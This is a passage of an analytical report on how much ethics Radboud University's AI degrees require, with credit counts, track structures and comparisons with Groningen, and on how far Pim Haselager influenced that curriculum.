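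This arrangement weakens the argument from timing, because a laboratory can avoid a late review by bringing in an ethicist at the start, without making engineers deal with the ethics themselves. The argument from knowledge mostly still holds. Even an ethicist working beside the engineers won't see every choice about data, thresholds or missing values, and depends on them to notice when one needs discussion. The Abilene problem may also return if others in the laboratory stop looking for ethical issues because that is now somebody's job.

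### Taking part or taking over

Haselager holds that researchers must take part in the ethics of their work, but he never explicitly says in his published articles or interviews that they should do without outside ethicists. The 2009 article suggests the opposite. In it, Haselager and colleagues agreed with Jens Clausen that bioethics was well prepared for the issues BCIs raise. They also drew on bioethical discussions of clinical research and included independent review in their list of ethical requirements without objecting to it.

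His arguments support only the weaker claim. They show that an ethicist who never talks to the engineers will miss things, but the engineers will miss things too, especially when they want the device to work. In the consent protocol, the researchers who know the patient best are the wrong people to judge whether the patient said yes, and the article gives that job to colleagues who do not know the question.

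## How much ethics does Radboud's AI curriculum contain, and how far is that his doing?

In 2025–2026, every student in Radboud's bachelor's or master's programme in AI had to pass a course on ethics or the societal implications of AI. These courses were a small part of each degree, but as large as the compulsory courses in some central technical subjects. Haselager's role is harder to establish, because the university's documents describe the courses without naming the people who designed them.

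### The compulsory courses

European universities measure study load in European Credits (EC). One EC is 28 hours of study, and a full year is 60 EC. Radboud University's bachelor's and master's regulations, both titled *Education and Examination Regulations 2025-2026*, list the credits for each course. The online copies of both are marked "draft" on every page, so the final rules may differ in detail.

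| Degree | Compulsory course | Study load | Share of degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | Societal Impact of AI | 6 of 180 EC (168 hours) | 3.3% |
| Master's | Ethics for AI | 6 of 120 EC (168 hours) | 5% |
| Both | | 12 of 300 EC (336 hours) | 4% |

Four percent is more than it sounds, because 6 EC is a tenth of a year's study. Radboud's bachelor's programme also requires 6 EC of Deep Learning, and a master's student can graduate with as little as 6 EC of machine learning.

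Ethics for AI was already compulsory for all master's students in 2019, according to Radboud University, and by May 2024 *BSc in Artificial Intelligence* listed Societal Impact of AI as a compulsory second-year course.

The 4% applies only to students who take both degrees at Radboud, and many don't. Radboud University's *Development dialogue Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a 2020 discussion with outside experts, notes that most graduates of the bachelor's programme went on to a master's in Amsterdam, while many of Radboud's master's students came from other universities. Some of these newcomers first take a pre-master's programme, made up of bachelor's courses that fill gaps in their knowledge. Of the five AI pre-master's programmes in 2025–2026, only the one for graduates of universities of applied sciences required Societal Impact of AI. One of the two for life scientists offered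 it as an option, and the other three didn't include it. An engineer could therefore earn a Radboud master's degree in AI with Ethics for AI as the only compulsory ethics course.

Counting two more courses, Sustainable AI and Explainable AI, would raise the bachelor's share from 3.3% to 6.7% (12 of 180 EC). Both are worth 3 EC and moved from the third-year electives into the compulsory second year in 2025–2026. Explainable AI, the study of how to make a system's outputs understandable to people, is directly relevant to Haselager's worry about opacity. But a course on it can consist almost entirely of mathematics, so 3.3% is the safer figure.

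Students who want more ethics can take it in the third year, when they choose 24 EC from a list of electives. In 2025–2026 the list included AI Ethics in Healthcare and a new course, Critical Intersectional Theories for AI, each worth 3 EC. Intersectional theories deal with how disadvantages such as those linked to race, gender and class combine. The new course had room for only 50 students. Taking both electives would bring a student to 18 of 180 EC, or 10%, on the most generous count.

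Counting credits also leaves out any ethics that lecturers teach inside technical courses. If a Deep Learning lecturer spends an hour on whose faces are missing from a training set, that hour counts as deep learning. A programme that taught all its ethics this way would have no ethics credits, but it might fit Haselager's view that researchers should deal with ethics during their work more closely than a programme with a separate ethics course.

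The requirements seem to have continued into 2026–2027. Radboud University's *Study programme* for the specialisation Machine Learning and Neural Computing still lists Ethics for AI as compulsory for all AI master's students. The evidence for the bachelor's programme is indirect. The provisional overview in Radboud University's *Study programme bachelor Artificial Intelligence year 2* has fifteen compulsory courses with the same credits as a year earlier, which suggests that little has changed but doesn't prove that every course remains. The full rules would show whether they all do, but in October 2026 the newest rules on Radboud University's *EER Faculty of Social Sciences* were still those for 2025–2026, under a heading for the new year.

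### What graduates should know

Radboud University's official learning outcomes state what graduates should know or be able to do. Bachelor's graduates should "have an eye for" the social and ethical implications of AI, with autonomy, privacy and robotics as examples, as part of a broader outcome on philosophy. The master's programme has a separate outcome, "Societal implications", which requires graduates to understand the ethical and societal implications of recent developments well enough to form an independent opinion.

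These demands are modest compared with the consent checks Haselager wanted brain-computer interface researchers to build into their experiments. A graduate could have a well-reasoned opinion about consent without ever having designed such a check. In both degrees, the outcomes on practical skills cover designing and improving programs but don't mention ethics. Both programmes have a general objective that students reflect critically on their own professional actions, which comes closer to his view. Still, a student could probably satisfy the outcomes on ethics by writing good essays, though the courses themselves may require more.

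### The Societal Impact track

The master's track that Haselager praised in February 2025 for training advisers on responsible innovation was called Societal Impact. In 2025–2026 it belonged to the specialisation Intelligent Technology. Its students took 18 EC of core courses, which meant choosing three of these seven:

- AI for Healthcare
- AI for Neurotechnology
- Advanced Brain Computer Interfacing
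- Human-Robot Interaction
- Text and Multimedia Mining
- Computer Graphics and Computer Vision
- New Media Lab

Most of these courses look technical from their titles. Each of the seven was also a core option in one of the specialisation's other two tracks, Neurotechnology and Healthcare or Interactive Agents, so the Societal Impact track had no core course of its own. A student could complete its core with text mining, computer graphics and brain-computer interfaces.

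The technical core is justified, since someone who advises a hospital on AI needs to know how the software works. The other 81 of the degree's 120 EC consisted of 18 EC of specialisation electives, 18 EC of free electives and 45 EC for a research project, with or without an internship. A student could spend much of that time on societal questions involving users, law or policy, but this depended on the student's choices and on what was available. One of the track's electives, AI and Journalism, disappeared in 2025–2026 without a replacement.

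A motivated student could put together the kind of degree Haselager praised, but apart from Ethics for AI, which every master's student took, the compulsory part of the curriculum did little to guarantee it.

Radboud seems to be dropping the name of its Societal Impact of AI track while leaving students free to choose similar courses. The master's programme now has a specialisation called Human Centered Intelligent Systems. In March 2026, Radboud University's *Human Centered Intelligent Systems* page still listed Societal Impact of AI as one of the specialisation's three tracks, beside Technology Design and a dual degree with the University of Glasgow. By October, the university's *Study programme* page for the specialisation, which links to a course overview for 2027–2028, no longer listed the track, and ethics was one possible focus for 30 EC of electives. The missing entry doesn't prove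 that Radboud has decided to abolish the track.

The dual degree, AI and the Digital Society, is still on offer. Under the 2025–2026 rules, students spend the first year in Nijmegen and earn 45 EC there. Of these, 21 EC are compulsory and include Ethics for AI, and the other 24 EC come from eight mostly technical courses, such as medical imaging and human-robot interaction. In the second year, they take 50 EC of courses in Glasgow's master's programme in Digital Society and write a thesis worth 30 EC. They receive a diploma from each university. The dual degree does more than the Societal Impact track to ensure that students learn about society, because it includes a large block of Glasgow courses. But Haselager can claim less credit for it than for any other part of the curriculum, since another university does so much of the teaching.

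### Signs of Haselager's influence

Several details fit the idea that Haselager helped shape the curriculum. The master's outcome "Societal implications" has almost the same name as his chair. Two of the three examples in the bachelor's outcome, autonomy and robotics, were the subject of his 2005 article on whose goals a robot has. Introduction to Robotics, which he has listed among his courses, was compulsory for first-year students in 2025–2026 and worth 6 EC. Neurophilosophy, also on his list, was one of four core options in the master's specialisation Cognitive Computing.

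None of this is strong evidence. Autonomy and privacy come up in almost any discussion of AI ethics, and a course can keep its name when a new lecturer takes it over. When Haselager praised the track, he called it the master's degree "we now have", as any member of the department might, and didn't say that he had designed it.

The regulations, the programme pages and the notes from 2020 don't show that Haselager designed any of the courses, the track or the learning outcomes. He was not among the three people from Radboud who took part in the 2020 discussion, but that is weak evidence about his role, because the discussion was about student numbers and how the programme could stand out from its competitors. NVAO, the Dutch-Flemish accreditation organisation, approved the bachelor's programme in 2014 and again in 2020 (NVAO, *B Artificial Intelligence*). These decisions show that the programme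 met the required standard, but not whose ideas it followed.

### Other explanations

Radboud had reasons to teach ethics that did not depend on Haselager. The most important is a national agreement on what AI degrees should contain. *Frame of Reference* (Van der Meulen, Kwisthout et al., 2018) is the current version, written for KION, the platform through which Dutch AI programmes cooperate. It states that any reputable programme should pay attention to professional, legal and ethical issues, and that students should understand how new technology affects individuals, organisations and society. Radboud states that its learning outcomes fit this frame. The eleven authors included Johan Kwisthout, who teaches at Radboud, but not Haselager.

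The frame is a better explanation of why Radboud teaches ethics at all than of how much it teaches. A programme could give ethical issues some "attention" in a few guest lectures, but Radboud requires a 6 EC course in each degree. Somebody had to argue for that time against lecturers who wanted it for other subjects, and Haselager and his colleagues are all obvious candidates.

A faculty rule offers a second explanation, at least for the bachelor's programme. Bachelor's programmes in the Faculty of Social Sciences must have room for at least 6 EC of philosophy, which is exactly the size of Societal Impact of AI. But the rule doesn't mention ethics. The compulsory course Philosophy of Science already covers 3 EC, and a course on the philosophy of mind could cover the rest. The master's regulations have no such rule, so it can't explain Ethics for AI.

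Haselager's colleagues have also worked on these subjects. In a job advertisement from 2024 or earlier, Radboud University described the bachelor's programme as strongly emphasising "ethically responsible and ecologically sustainable AI", which was an aim of the whole department. In 2025 Kwisthout led a summer course on AI's effects on inequality, stereotypes, jobs and the environment, according to Summer Schools in Europe's *Critical AI Literacy*. The compulsory course Sustainable AI sounds closer to that work than to Haselager's research on responsibility and robots. But in the February 2025 interview Haselager did recommend taking the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals into account when designing AI.

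Comparing Radboud with another university could show whether it teaches an unusual amount of ethics. The University of Groningen's *Bachelor Teaching and Examination Regulations 2026/2027* require AI students to take twelve first-year courses of 5 EC each, none of them on ethics. Radboud's first year has no separate ethics course either. Groningen's bachelor's programme includes a course called Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, but Humane AI RUG's *University of Groningen (accredited WO courses)* doesn't state how many credits it carries or whether it is compulsory. If it is compulsory and also worth 5 EC, ethics would make up 2.8% of Groningen's programme and 3.3% of Radboud's, a difference of one credit. Very little of Radboud's ethics teaching would then be unusual enough to attribute to Haselager's influence.

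Radboud would therefore very probably require some ethics even if Haselager had never worked there. It is more plausible that he influenced what the courses contain, or helped secure a full 6 EC for them. Minutes of the department's planning meetings for these courses could show whether he did.
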